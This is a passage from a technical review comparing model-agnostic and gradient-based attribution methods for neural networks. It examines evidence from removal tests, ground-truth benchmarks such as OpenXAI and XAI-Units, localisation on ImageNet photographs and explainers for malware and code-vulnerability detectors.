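This shows that a high insertion score isn't enough to establish faithfulness, but the extreme case came from a map designed to exploit the test. Every masked image changes the network's activations to some extent, and Zhang and McMillan set no threshold at which the change becomes a problem. Their equivalent test for a vision transformer hides image patches instead of switching off channels, and it didn't separate the optimised maps from those of two established methods. On ResNet-50, RISE kept 38% of its score and Grad-CAM kept 43%. That gap is too small to suggest that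 rerouting affects model-agnostic methods much more than gradient-based ones.

### Comparing the two families

None of this evidence shows whether model-agnostic explainers are generally better or worse than gradient-based methods. Hooker and colleagues didn't test LIME, SHAP or occlusion. Computing time is one obstacle to testing them, because ROAR needs an attribution for every training and test image. Zhang and McMillan report that RISE took 6.34 seconds per image on one graphics card, so explaining all 1.33 million ImageNet photographs would take about 98 days before any retraining began.

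Zhang and colleagues included DeepSHAP in their ROAR test on CIFAR-10. Removing up to 70% of the pixels, starting with those it ranked most important, didn't lower accuracy, and the same was true of IG and Guided Backprop. They took this as evidence against the high reputation of Shapley values. But DeepSHAP is only a gradient-based approximation, so its failure doesn't show how KernelSHAP would perform. Its maps are also fine-grained, which ROAR penalises.

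Zhang and McMillan's insertion and deletion scores allow a more direct comparison. These are for ImageNet, with black as the replacement:

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet-50 | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.431 | 0.480 | 0.103 | 0.125 |
| IG | 0.098 | 0.154 | 0.039 | 0.065 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.339 | 0.395 | 0.075 | 0.117 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.453 | 0.563 | 0.102 | 0.139 |

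RISE does much better than IG on insertion but much worse on deletion, and the same reversal occurred on both networks with CUB-200. The grain of the maps could explain this, because restoring the scattered pixels that IG highlights doesn't reveal an object, whereas deleting them quickly makes a photograph look unnatural. Reporting only one of the two tests could make either family appear better.

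The comparison between RISE and Grad-CAM is more trustworthy because both produce coarse maps. Grad-CAM had the higher insertion score for both networks on both datasets, by 0.02 to 0.08, while each method scored better in two of the four deletion comparisons. Reading the weights therefore gave Grad-CAM a modest advantage on insertion but no clear one on deletion. Even this result needs to be repeated with other replacement values.

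Zhang and colleagues compared LIME with IG on a recurrent network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Their test hides random sets of words and checks whether the total score of the hidden words predicts the change in output. They list LIME, but not IG, among the methods that identified important words. LIME has an advantage in this test because it also computes its scores from copies of the review with random words missing. The result shows that LIME predicts the effect of hiding words well, which is useful, but it doesn't show that LIME better explains how the network processed the original review.

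## How do the methods score where the right answer is known?

Removal tests judge an attribution indirectly, by how the network's output changes. A more direct test compares the scores with the correct answer, which must be known in advance. For this, researchers mainly use models so simple that their coefficients are the answer, networks built by hand so that they know what every weight does, or images assembled so that only one part should matter.

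Knowing the rule that produced the labels isn't enough to score an attribution, because the network may rely on other features. In *OpenXAI*, Agarwal, Ley and colleagues (2022) describe a dataset whose labels depend only on features A and B. If A is correlated with C and B with D, a network can predict the labels accurately from C and D alone. A faithful attribution would then highlight C and D, and anyone comparing it with the labelling rule would mark it wrong.

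### When the coefficients are the answer

OpenXAI is a benchmark for tables of numbers, such as credit applications and medical records, and not for raw input. For each table, Agarwal and colleagues trained a logistic regression, which adds up the features with weights w and converts the sum to a probability:

p = σ(w₁x₁ + … + w_dx_d + b)

Here σ is the sigmoid function, and the weights are the known answer. The benchmark explains up to 1,000 predictions per table with six methods, plus a control that assigns random scores. One of its measures is pairwise rank agreement, the share of feature pairs that a method puts in the same order as the weights do:

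| Method | Home loans | Income | Diabetes | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, SmoothGrad, IG | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.923 | 0.881 | 0.980 | 0.978 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.603 | 0.627 | 0.488 | 0.573 |
| Gradient times input | 0.599 | 0.538 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| Random scores | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.470 | 0.495 |

KernelSHAP looks barely better than guessing. On the home-loan data, it put fewer features in exactly the right position than random scores did (0.029 against 0.046).

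The gradient's perfect score follows from the formula and could have been predicted without an experiment. The slope of p with respect to xᵢ is p(1 − p)wᵢ. The factor p(1 − p) is positive and the same for every feature, so the slopes always have the same order and signs as the weights. SmoothGrad averages this factor over noisy copies of the input, which changes the size of the slopes but not their order.

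KernelSHAP and gradient times input do badly because they measure contributions instead of slopes. Contributions and slopes can rank features in opposite orders, as in the example of the two investments, and this benchmark counts only the order of the weights as correct. Agarwal and colleagues say such findings can help identify the limitations of existing methods, but I think KernelSHAP's results in the table mostly reflect this difference in what is measured.

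The signs support this reading. On the home-loan data, KernelSHAP's feature agreement and sign agreement were both 0.195, so when it picked one of the right features, it almost always gave it the right sign. The benchmark scales the features to run from 0 to 1, and multiplying a weight by a positive number can easily change its rank but can't change its sign.

IG's perfect score also depends on a software option. Agarwal and colleagues turned off the final multiplication by each feature's change from the baseline, which leaves only the average gradient along the path. Ordinary IG with a zero baseline would have multiplied each weight by xᵢ and a shared constant. That gives the same ranking as gradient times input, so it would have scored 0.599 instead of 1.000 on the home-loan data.

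LIME's settings also helped it. It added a little Gaussian noise to each feature and did not bin the values, which makes it nearly the same as C-LIME, the version whose average scores equal SmoothGrad's. Its remaining errors probably come from sampling and from how it weights the noisy copies. The more common binned version of LIME could have agreed less well with the weights.

### From coefficients to trained networks

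The benchmark also includes small neural networks with two hidden layers of 100 units. Their weights don't give the correct scores, so Agarwal and colleagues added a little noise to the features each method ranked highest and measured how much the prediction changed. On the heart-disease data, the change was 0.089 for the plain gradient, 0.088 for SmoothGrad and LIME, 0.085 for IG, 0.079 for gradient times input and 0.073 for KernelSHAP, compared with 0.047 for random scores. Small amounts of noise favour methods that rank by slope, as Han and colleagues had found with their life-expectancy network. Even so, KernelSHAP is much closer to the others here than in the comparison with coefficients.

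To get a known answer for more complicated models, the benchmark generates artificial data in well-separated clusters. The features are independent of each other, and each cluster has its own list of features that affect the label. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the most accurate possible model must use the intended features, because no correlated features can replace them. This removes the problem with A, B, C and D, but only for a model that reaches the highest possible accuracy. Their trained network got 90.32% of these labels right, and the logistic regression got 81.76%.

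They also measured stability by changing each input by about 0.00001 and comparing the explanations. IG was the most stable on average, while LIME, KernelSHAP and SmoothGrad were far less stable. The model was a logistic regression, which has the same weights for every input, so the known answer stayed the same. The three unstable methods all draw random samples, and the measure divides any change in the explanation by the tiny change in the input, which greatly magnifies sampling noise. SmoothGrad scored poorly on stability even though it ranked the features perfectly.

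### Networks built by hand

In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) avoid uncertainty about what a network learned in training by setting its weights by hand. Their approach is modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which check one small behaviour at a time. Each artificial dataset comes with a network that performs a single known kind of reasoning with perfect accuracy, so a method's strange answer can't be due to the network having learned something unexpected.

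In the simplest test, the output is a weighted sum of the features. In others, one feature cancels another, one feature changes another's weight, or the output depends on a feature being zero. When the benchmark supplies all the correct scores, it usually measures mean squared error, which reflects the size of the scores as well as their order.

Small functions of the same kinds show how far the methods can diverge. These scores all use a zero baseline:

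| Function and input | Gradient | IG | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum: 3x₁ − 2x₂ at (1, 4) | (3, −2) | (3, −8) | (3, −8) | (3, −8) |
| Cancellation: ReLU(x − c) at x = 0.8, c = 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0.4, −0.4) | (0, −0.8) |
| Interaction: x + ReLU(2x + 10c − 10) at x = 2, c = 1 | (3, 10) | (3.14, 2.86) | (4, 2) | (6, 4) |

For the weighted sum, the scores depend on what the test's designer counts as correct. The gradient scores perfectly if the correct answer is the weights (3, −2), as in OpenXAI. If the correct answer is the contributions (3, −8), the other three methods score perfectly and the gradient has a mean squared error of 18.

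Cancellation is a harder case. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient with a normal temperature, which might usually lower a medical model's estimate of risk but means little if the patient has just received a drug that lowers fever. In the function above, c = 1 cancels x. The ReLU is off along the whole straight line from the baseline to the input, so IG gives both features an attribution of zero. Shapley values give x a positive attribution and c an equal negative one, because in half of the orders x is added first and raises the output before c lowers it. A doctor would probably find the Shapley values more useful, but both sets of attributions correctly sum to zero.

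The interaction function shows a problem with using hand-built networks as tests, since gradient-based scores can depend on constants that don't affect the output for any valid input. For any x between 0 and 5, the output is x when the category c is 0 and 3x when c is 1. Replacing both 10s in the formula with 100s doesn't change these outputs. It doesn't change Shapley values or occlusion scores either, because those methods only set c to 0 or 1. But the gradient for c rises from 10 to 100, and IG's scores change from (3.14, 2.86) to (2.15, 3.85), so IG now gives most of the credit to c instead of x.

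Gradient-based methods therefore depend on how the network behaves when c is 0.4, a value no real input has. The designer chose that behaviour for convenience, and a different choice could make IG look better or worse. The same problem arises in trained networks. Their behaviour between categories also affects IG's attributions, and it is largely arbitrary because no training example constrains it.

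In some of the other tests, scores depend more on a method's settings than on its family. Lee and colleagues describe a model that predicts a heart condition from a patient's heart rate, where a rate of 0 is the most alarming value. For a rate of 0, IG with a zero baseline gives the feature no credit, and neither does occlusion or KernelSHAP if it replaces hidden values with zero. A baseline of 70 beats a minute fixes the problem for all three. Gradient times input has no baseline to change, so it still returns zero.

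In another test, some features add the same amount to every class's logit. They have no effect on the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Lee and colleagues therefore penalise methods that give these features large scores. But a method that explains a single logit is correct to give them large scores, so the test is fair only when every method explains the probability.

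The shattered gradients test measures the stability of scores rather than comparing them with known correct ones. Its standard example is ReLU(x − 100). Moving x from 99.9 to 100.1 raises the output from 0 to 0.1. Gradient times input jumps from 0 to 100.1, but IG with a zero baseline rises only from 0 to 0.1, like the output, because it averages the gradient along the path from the baseline.

Hand-built tests are good at finding mistakes in software. Lee and colleagues used theirs to identify a discrepancy in how a popular attribution library implements a method. The tests are less suited to ranking methods, since a method's average score would depend on how many tests of each kind the designer included. They also differ from a network for photographs, which has millions of weights learned in training rather than set by hand.

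### Images with a known object

For images, Lee and colleagues place a geometric shape or a dinosaur on a textured background and train a network to recognise it. They control the object's position, size, rotation and colour, so they know which pixels belong to it. They score each method based on how much of its attribution falls on those pixels.

The balanced version shows every object on every background equally often, so the background can't help the network predict the label. In the imbalanced version, some objects appear more often on certain backgrounds. A network could then learn to use the background texture, like the classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow, and a faithful attribution would highlight the background and score lower. Even on balanced images, we know which pixels carry information about the label, but a particular network may use only some of them, such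 as those in the dinosaur's tail, and we don't know which.

Natural photographs offer weaker knowledge still. People can outline the object, but they can't rule out that the background matters. Localisation scores measure how well an attribution finds the outlined object anyway. *Playing the Network Backward* reports them for 565 ImageNet photographs from 50 classes and three networks: VGG-16 and ResNet-50, which are convolutional, and ViT-B/16, a transformer that cuts the image into square patches. In its pointing game, a method scores a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies inside the object:

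| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.738 | 0.556 | 0.361 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.706 |
| IG | 0.770 | 0.635 | 0.513 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.873 | – |
| LIME | 0.972 | 0.926 | 0.897 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.954 | 0.965 | 0.961 |

The model-agnostic explainers score better than the gradient-based methods on all three networks, often by a wide margin. The results for pixel removal are mixed. On ResNet-50, LIME and IG had almost the same removal score (5.99 and 5.83, where lower is better). IG did better on VGG-16, and LIME did better on ViT-B/16.

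### Why patches win the pointing game

LIME and KernelSHAP divided each photograph into about 80 superpixels and gave every pixel in a superpixel the same score. All the pixels in the top superpixel, typically about 1,000, therefore tied for the highest score, while IG gave its highest score to a single pixel. The pointing game counts a tie as a hit if any of the tied pixels lies inside the object. A superpixel with 900 pixels of grass and 100 of dog is a hit, although a pixel picked at random from it would miss nine times out of ten. Under this rule, a map that gave every pixel the same value would get a perfect score.

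*Playing the Network Backward* corrects for this in two ways. The first picks one of the tied pixels at random. LIME's score on ResNet-50 then falls from 0.926 to 0.729, below SmoothGrad's 0.789, and KernelSHAP's falls from 0.965 to 0.825. IG's score stays at 0.635 because it had no ties.

The second averages every map over the same grid of 16 × 16-pixel cells before finding the highest score. This removes the fine noise that can put a gradient map's brightest dot in the wrong place:

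| Method | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.812 | 0.630 | 0.382 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.915 | 0.919 | 0.835 |
| IG | 0.860 | 0.743 | 0.543 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.920 | 0.959 | – |
| LIME | 0.899 | 0.844 | 0.786 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.894 | 0.912 | 0.903 |

When the maps have the same resolution, LIME and KernelSHAP still beat IG on all three networks, so patch size explains only part of their advantage. But SmoothGrad now beats LIME on all three and KernelSHAP on two. A version of LRP that amplifies positive weights reaches 0.958 on ResNet-50 and 0.968 on ViT-B/16, ahead of both model-agnostic explainers. At equal resolution, access to the weights therefore doesn't predict which method finds the object best.

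Another measure, attribution localisation, adds up the absolute scores inside the object and divides by the total. It has no rule about ties, and the gaps between methods are smaller. On ResNet-50, IG scored 0.510, LIME 0.553, KernelSHAP 0.558, Grad-CAM 0.664 and the same LRP variant 0.711.

Differences in settings also complicate these comparisons. The researchers tried four step counts for IG and chose the one that localised best on a separate set of photographs, but they used one fixed setting each for LIME and KernelSHAP. LIME filled each hidden superpixel with its average colour, while KernelSHAP used the average colour of the whole image. Hiding a plain patch of sky therefore barely changed the picture for LIME but could change it considerably for KernelSHAP. This choice, rather than how the two methods fit their regressions, may explain some of the difference between them.

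### Finding the object without explaining the network

Software that outlines objects would do extremely well on every localisation test without using the network at all, so a good localisation score can't by itself establish that an attribution method is faithful to the network. A very low score is a useful warning when there is independent reason to think the network relies on the object.

Superpixels make this problem worse because they follow the outlines in the photograph, so those outlines remain in the map even when the scores change. *Playing the Network Backward* compared maps before and after randomising the networks' convolutional and linear layers. On VGG-16, KernelSHAP's edge patterns still had a correlation of 0.868 with the originals, although the rank correlation of its scores was only 0.075. LIME's edge correlation was 0.864.

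The paper's own method shows localisation and removal scores moving apart. It is a variant of LRP with a setting called temperature, which controls how narrowly the backward pass concentrates on the strongest routes through the network. On ViT-B/16, with the other settings fixed, three temperatures gave:

| Temperature | Share of attribution inside the object | Removal score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
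| 0.3 | 0.723 | 7.64 |
| 0.7 | 0.556 | 6.97 |
| 1.0 | 0.461 | 7.42 |

Of the three temperatures, the lowest gave the best localisation and the worst removal score. The network and the photographs were the same throughout, so at least one of these measures doesn't track faithfulness. Removal scores also have faults, and we can't tell from the table which measure to believe. But the paper acknowledges that a narrower map can leave out evidence the network used from outside the object, which would explain the pattern.

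### Do the rankings transfer?

The two pointing-game tables also show how each method's score changes with the network. The plain gradient's score falls steeply from VGG-16 to ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, and so does IG's, even after averaging over the grid. KernelSHAP's score barely changes, at 0.826, 0.825 and 0.833 with one pixel drawn from each tie. This is the best evidence here that querying a model has an advantage over reading its derivatives, because the explainer works the same way whatever the network contains.

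Not all model-agnostic explainers share this advantage, though. By the same one-pixel measure, LIME's score fell from 0.826 on VGG-16 to 0.729 and 0.693 on the other two networks. A gradient-based method can also handle the change of network if its backward pass suits the new one, as the LRP variant did. Three networks are too few to separate the effect of architecture from that of training.

To see how the methods did on different photographs, the researchers ran ViT-B/16 on Pascal VOC, where one picture can contain several kinds of object. They generated an explanation for each kind, using the closest of the network's classes, such as "sorrel" for a horse. All the scores fell. KernelSHAP scored highest in the pointing game, at 0.793, followed by LIME at 0.785, both under the generous rule for ties. SmoothGrad scored 0.557 and IG 0.388.

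On ImageNet photographs, IG placed more of its attribution on the object than the plain gradient did (0.458 against 0.411). On Pascal VOC, the two scored about the same (0.292 for IG and 0.295 for the gradient). Even a difference between two closely related methods may therefore not hold on another dataset.

### When the answer has no location

Localisation assumes that the evidence is somewhere in particular. In a recording of vibrations or a heartbeat, it may instead be a frequency, which is a pattern spread over the whole recording. Take a detector that receives four readings and measures how strongly they alternate:

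f = (x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄)² / 16

The readings (1, −1, 1, −1) and (2, 0, 2, 0) both give an output of 1. We know that the detector uses only the alternation, which is the same in both, although the second set has a higher average.

With a zero baseline, IG gives the first recording scores of (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25) and the second (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0). Shapley values are identical to IG's for both. The second list suggests that only two readings matter, although the detector responds to the contrast between all four. An engineer could not tell from either list that the detector responds to alternation.

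Changing the features solves the problem in this example. We can describe each recording by its average level and the strength of each frequency, and convert that description back into readings whenever the detector needs them. IG and Shapley values then both give the alternating frequency a score of 1 and every other feature a score of 0, for both recordings. However, we would have to suspect that frequency matters to choose these features, and a network that responds to a brief spike would be easier to explain with the original readings.

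## Which family does better on malware bytecode and source code?

Nobody can judge by eye whether the scores for half a million bytecode instructions look right, so the choice of method depends more heavily on measurements. Warnecke and colleagues made the most useful comparison for this purpose, because they ran the same six methods on two systems with engineered features and two raw-input networks:

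| System | What it detects | Input | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mimicus+ | malicious PDFs | 135 engineered features | two hidden layers |
| Drebin+ | Android malware | thousands of extracted features | two hidden layers |
| DAMD | Android malware | up to about 520,000 instructions | convolutional |
| VulDeePecker | security flaws in C and C++ code | 50 code tokens | recurrent |

The four rebuilt systems ranged in accuracy from 90.8% for VulDeePecker to 99.4% for Mimicus+. DAMD is a rebuilt version of the Android network by McLaughlin and colleagues. VulDeePecker reads short slices of a program, in which tokens such as VAR0 and FUN0 replace the programmer's own names.

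The gradient-based methods were the plain gradient, IG and ε-LRP. The model-agnostic ones were LIME, KernelSHAP and LEMNA, which its inventors designed for security. Where LIME fits one linear model to the altered copies, LEMNA fits a weighted mixture of K linear models:

f(x) = Σⱼ πⱼ(βⱼ · x + εⱼ), for j = 1, …, K

Here πⱼ is the weight of model j, βⱼ holds its coefficients and εⱼ is random noise. A mixture can follow a curved decision boundary that a single linear model would miss. LEMNA also uses the fused lasso, which penalises differences between the coefficients of neighbouring features, so adjacent instructions tend to get similar scores. *Explaining DL*, the code page for the method, demonstrates it on a recurrent network that finds where functions start in a compiled program.

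### The removal scores

Warnecke and colleagues removed the highest-ranked features step by step and recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted. On Mimicus+ and Drebin+ they set the features to zero. On DAMD they replaced each instruction with a no-op, which does nothing, and on VulDeePecker they replaced each token's embedding with zeros. The area under the resulting curve is the removal score, and lower is better:

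| Method | Mimicus+ | Drebin+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.206 | 0.446 | 0.499 | 0.574 |
| LRP | 0.213 | 0.474 | 0.504 | 0.625 |
| Plain gradient | 0.213 | 0.472 | 0.858 | 0.856 |
| LIME | 0.257 | 0.580 | 0.919 | 0.571 |
| LEMNA | 0.405 | 0.656 | 0.983 | 0.764 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.565 | 0.891 | 0.966 | 0.869 |

IG had the best score on three systems and was within 0.003 of the best on the fourth. On DAMD, IG and LRP were the only methods whose top-ranked instructions had much effect on the output.

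Warnecke and colleagues conclude that gradient-based methods rank better than model-agnostic ones on every criterion, but their removal scores don't quite support this. LIME averages 0.582 over the four systems, better than the plain gradient's 0.600, and it also beats LRP on VulDeePecker.

The plain gradient does well on engineered features and badly on raw input, I think because it measures slopes rather than contributions. The features of Mimicus+ and Drebin+ are all 0 or 1, and multiplying the gradient by 1 changes nothing, so the plain gradient equals gradient times input for every feature that is present. In a ReLU network, ε-LRP also equals gradient times input, so we would expect the near ties between the plain gradient and LRP on these two systems. In raw input, each instruction or token enters the network as an embedding, whose numbers can take any value. The gradient describes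 the effect of a slight change to that embedding, but the test removes the whole token.

### Raw input or long input?

It is tempting to read the DAMD column as proof that model-agnostic explainers fail on raw input. But VulDeePecker also takes raw input, and LIME did as well as IG there. Subtracting IG's score from each model-agnostic score and sorting the systems by input length gives a different picture:

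| System | Inputs | LIME minus IG | LEMNA minus IG | KernelSHAP minus IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulDeePecker | 50 | −0.003 | 0.190 | 0.295 |
| Mimicus+ | 135 | 0.051 | 0.199 | 0.359 |
| Drebin+ | thousands | 0.134 | 0.210 | 0.445 |
| DAMD | up to about 520,000 | 0.420 | 0.484 | 0.467 |

All three gaps grow with the number of inputs. Their size doesn't depend on whether the inputs are raw, because networks with raw inputs have both the smallest gaps and the largest.

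The number of samples may explain much of this. LIME and LEMNA queried the network on 500 altered copies of each input for every system. That is ten copies per token on VulDeePecker, but only one per thousand instructions on the longest application. Each filter in McLaughlin and colleagues' network responds to eight consecutive instructions. If LIME hides half the instructions at random, a given run of eight survives intact in one copy out of 256, or about two of the 500, so LIME would have very few samples in which the network responds to the pattern LIME is supposed to find.

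IG used only 64 steps on DAMD, but each backward pass returns a slope for every instruction, whereas each query to the model returns one number. Having the weights therefore saves computation, but the experiment doesn't show how LIME would do with 50,000 perturbed copies, or with the instructions grouped into a few dozen blocks, as pixels are normally grouped into superpixels when LIME is used on photographs.

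The test could also have favoured IG because it removes features by setting them to zero, which matches IG's baseline of zeros. However, Warnecke and colleagues describe LIME and KernelSHAP as hiding features the same way, so the match can't easily explain IG's lead over those two. It may have helped IG against the plain gradient, which has no baseline. Warnecke and colleagues also didn't retrain the networks, so part of every fall in the score may have occurred because a program full of no-ops is unusual input.

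Four systems are too few to separate the effect of input length from that of other differences, including architecture and training data. KernelSHAP also did badly on inputs of only 50 tokens, so length can't fully explain its poor results. For someone who has the weights of a network like DAMD, IG and LRP are still clearly the better choice at these settings. On short pieces of code, the removal scores give no reason to prefer IG to LIME.

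### How much is left to read

Because long lists of scores are hard to use, Warnecke and colleagues also measured sparsity. They scaled each list of scores to between −1 and 1 and calculated the share within a distance r of zero, for every r from 0 to 1. The area under the resulting curve is close to 1 when almost all the scores are negligible. On DAMD, IG scored 0.999, LRP 0.964 and the plain gradient 0.949, compared with 0.833 for LIME, 0.713 for KernelSHAP and 0.625 for LEMNA. The differences were smaller on Mimicus+, where IG scored 0.858 and LIME 0.752.

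For one application from the GoldDream malware family, LRP gave 14 instructions a scaled score above 0.2, while LEMNA gave 2,048 instructions a score that high. LEMNA's fused lasso probably contributes to the difference, because it spreads a high score over neighbouring instructions.

The network's design may explain why the gradient-based lists are so short. If the rebuilt network keeps only the strongest response of each of 64 filters, and each filter spans eight instructions, at most 64 × 8 = 512 instructions can have a nonzero slope. The rest score exactly zero, however long the application is. With a sampling method, these zeros have to be estimated from the network's outputs.

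Sparsity alone is not evidence of faithfulness. A method that picked one instruction at random and scored all the others zero would do extremely well on sparsity, so Warnecke and colleagues require a method to be both sparse and accurate.

### Changing lists and empty lists

They ran each method three times on the same inputs and measured how much the top ten features overlapped, or the top 50 for DAMD:

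| Method | Mimicus+ | Drebin+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, IG, LRP | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| LIME | 0.446 | 0.480 | 0.040 | 0.446 |
| LEMNA | 0.304 | 0.421 | 0.016 | 0.416 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.411 | 0.257 | 0.007 | 0.440 |

On DAMD, two runs of LIME shared two of their top 50 instructions on average, and two runs of KernelSHAP usually shared none. An analyst who acted on one of these lists would investigate mostly random instructions. On VulDeePecker, the overlap of 0.44 is only about twice the 0.2 expected from two random selections of ten tokens out of 50.

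The model-agnostic methods sometimes returned no explanation. For one harmless application in Drebin+, KernelSHAP gave every feature a score of zero. Warnecke and colleagues trace this to an imbalance in the data. Only a few features make an application malicious, so removing features at random often turns malware into a harmless application but almost never does the reverse. For a harmless application, the regression therefore has little change in the prediction to attribute to any feature.

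To estimate the scale of the problem, they assumed that at least 5% of the altered copies must fall in the opposite class. About 97% of malicious applications in Drebin+ met this condition, but only 24% of harmless ones did. For DAMD, the figures were 95% and 6%. The average failure rate across the four systems is a third in their appendix table but 29% in the accompanying text.

These percentages don't count empty explanations, because a regression on the network's probability, or better still its logit, can use changes too small to switch the class. A different setting might therefore fix some of the failures.

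I also doubt that IG escapes the problem as completely as its perfect record suggests. The network probably also classifies an application with every feature set to zero as harmless. With a zero baseline, IG would then have almost no difference in output to divide among the features, so its scores for a harmless application would sum to about zero. IG would still return a list of scores, but they might tell the analyst very little. The plain gradient returned an explanation where KernelSHAP failed. It highlighted the touchscreen, the internet permission and the setting that makes an application appear in the phone's launcher, all of which are common in malware too. Warnecke and colleagues regard this combination as an artefact of the dataset.

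### Speed

These are the average times in seconds per input, without a graphics processor:

| Method | Mimicus+ | Drebin+ | DAMD | VulDeePecker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.000008 | 0.008 | 0.011 | 0.0008 |
| LRP | 0.000002 | 0.008 | 0.013 | 0.029 |
| IG | 0.00005 | 0.11 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| LIME | 0.028 | 0.031 | 0.74 | 0.030 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.43 | 9.1 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| LEMNA | 2.6 | 4.6 | 690 | 6.1 |

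The tiny times for Mimicus+ come from processing the whole dataset in one batch. LEMNA needed about an hour for the largest application.

LIME's reported times on Drebin+ and VulDeePecker are shorter than IG's, but the times for the model-agnostic methods exclude creating the altered copies and querying the network, which may well be the slowest part. Warnecke and colleagues say that IG and LRP take less than 50 milliseconds, but their own summary gives IG a slower average of 0.3 seconds. Even with a graphics processor, IG's average over the four systems is about 0.11 seconds. These times wouldn't delay an analyst looking at one file, but they add up for someone explaining every file in a large collection.

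Explainers that produce rules are much slower. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (2020) timed five model-agnostic methods on ten Android malware datasets. Anchors took between 58 and 158 times as long as LIME, and LORE, another rule-based method, took even longer. Generating the explanations with these two methods took nearly two months.

### Copying a network to explain it

An outside auditor without the weights can use LIME, or can train a new network to imitate the original's predictions and run LRP on the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried the second approach on the Drebin+ and Mimicus+ networks. They trained copies with one, two or three layers, because an auditor wouldn't know the original's design.

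On Drebin+, the top ten features LRP found in a copy of the network overlapped with those from the original by about 0.7, and on Mimicus+ by about 0.55. Warnecke and colleagues consider explaining a copy a good alternative to using model-agnostic explainers. On Drebin+, however, the copies agreed more with each other (about 0.85) than with the original, so some of the features LRP found reflected the copies rather than the original. The experiment also assumed unlimited queries and covered only engineered features. Copying a network that takes half a million instructions as input would be much harder, and Warnecke and colleagues did not test it.

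### Do the highlighted lines make sense?

Because the lists were sparse, Warnecke and colleagues could look up what the instructions highlighted for DAMD do. In every GoldDream application, IG and LRP highlighted the same sequence of instructions, from a function that intercepts text messages and phone calls, stores the details in a file and later sends them to a server. This is encouraging because it connects a score on bare operation codes with something the malware does. But the analysts already knew the malware families and could read the surrounding code.

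The explanations for VulDeePecker were harder to use. In one example, the program reserves space for 50 characters and then copies 100 into it with memmove. LIME highlighted memmove and counted an earlier call, wmemset, as evidence against a flaw, while IG highlighted wmemset as evidence for one. A programmer would prefer LIME's answer, since memmove causes the overflow, but the network may have learned to react to wmemset. Warnecke and colleagues also found high scores on semicolons, brackets and equals signs, and suspect the network overfitted its training data.

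Pintore, Piras and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Line-Level Localization Ability of Learning-Based Code Vulnerability Detection Models*, measured how often this kind of mismatch occurs. They tested three transformers that classify whole C and C++ functions as vulnerable or not, and compared the attributions with the lines known to contain the flaw. They computed the attributions with IG, with a version of LRP for transformers, and from the networks' attention weights, which describe how strongly each token draws on the others.

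They added up the token scores in each line and scaled the totals to run from 0 to 1. If rₗ is the score of line l, and gₗ is 1 for a flawed line and 0 for any other, the alignment is

DA = Σₗ min(rₗ, gₗ) / Σₗ max(rₗ, gₗ)

Alignment equals 1 when the flawed lines score 1 and all the others score 0. The two most accurate detectors had F1 scores of 0.91 and 0.93, but their alignment with integrated gradients (IG) was only 0.096 and 0.078. The other attribution methods gave similar results, and no detector exceeded 0.14 with any of them. One detector had an F1 score of 0.10 after training on different data, but its alignment with IG was 0.138, higher than either accurate detector's.

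Pintore and colleagues conclude that the detectors mostly rely on lines that aren't vulnerable. But the alignment measure exaggerates the problem, because every small score on a harmless line lowers it. If a 20-line function has one flawed line that scores 1, and the other 19 lines score 0.3 each, the ranking is perfect but the alignment is 1 / (1 + 19 × 0.3), or about 0.15. The networks also read at most 510 tokens of code, which cut short 426 of the roughly 1,000 vulnerable functions, in some cases perhaps before the flawed line.

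One example suggests that a detector had learned a shortcut. The flaw was a call to strcpy, which can copy more text than fits, but the attention scores were higher for other lines, including one with memcpy. That detector's training data has memcpy in 766 of 10,018 vulnerable functions and strcpy in only 36. To confirm the shortcut, we would also need to know how often each appears in harmless functions. The study didn't include LIME or SHAP, so it can't show whether the poor results are due more to the detectors or to the gradient-based and attention scores.

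### Do the families separate on engineered features?

Bhusal, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, trained another network on the same 135 PDF features and printed the top ten features from eight methods. They report that IG, DeepLIFT, GradientSHAP and gradient times input gave similar rankings, while LIME, SHAP and occlusion gave very different ones. Counting how many features each list shares with IG's top ten gives a less tidy result:

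| Method | Features shared with IG's top ten |
|---|---|
| DeepLIFT | 10 |
| Gradient times input | 8 |
| SHAP | 6 |
| GradientSHAP | 3 |
| Plain gradient, LIME, occlusion | 1 each |

SHAP, which only queries the network, agrees with IG more than GradientSHAP or the plain gradient does. We would expect this if the main division is between methods that measure contributions and methods that measure slopes. However, this comparison rests on one set of feature lists, and the order of the features can vary from file to file.

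Bhusal and colleagues also asked a malware expert to read the lists. The expert would trust only methods that ranked pos_image_avg, a measure of where images appear in the document, first. IG and DeepLIFT did, but neither of their lists includes the two counts of JavaScript. Those counts dominated IG's explanations of malicious files in Warnecke and colleagues' network, and 88% of the malicious documents contained JavaScript, compared with 6% of the harmless ones. Both explanations may be faithful, because the networks were trained separately. The expert's preference is one person's judgement of plausibility.

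### SHAP and overlapping features

Features computed from the same file tend to overlap. Packing a Windows program, which means compressing or encrypting its code, changes its byte counts, its entropy (a measure of how random the bytes look) and its readable text all at once. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (Mohseni, Raff and Gaur, 2026) argues that this overlap undermines SHAP, which treats features as separate contributors to a prediction.

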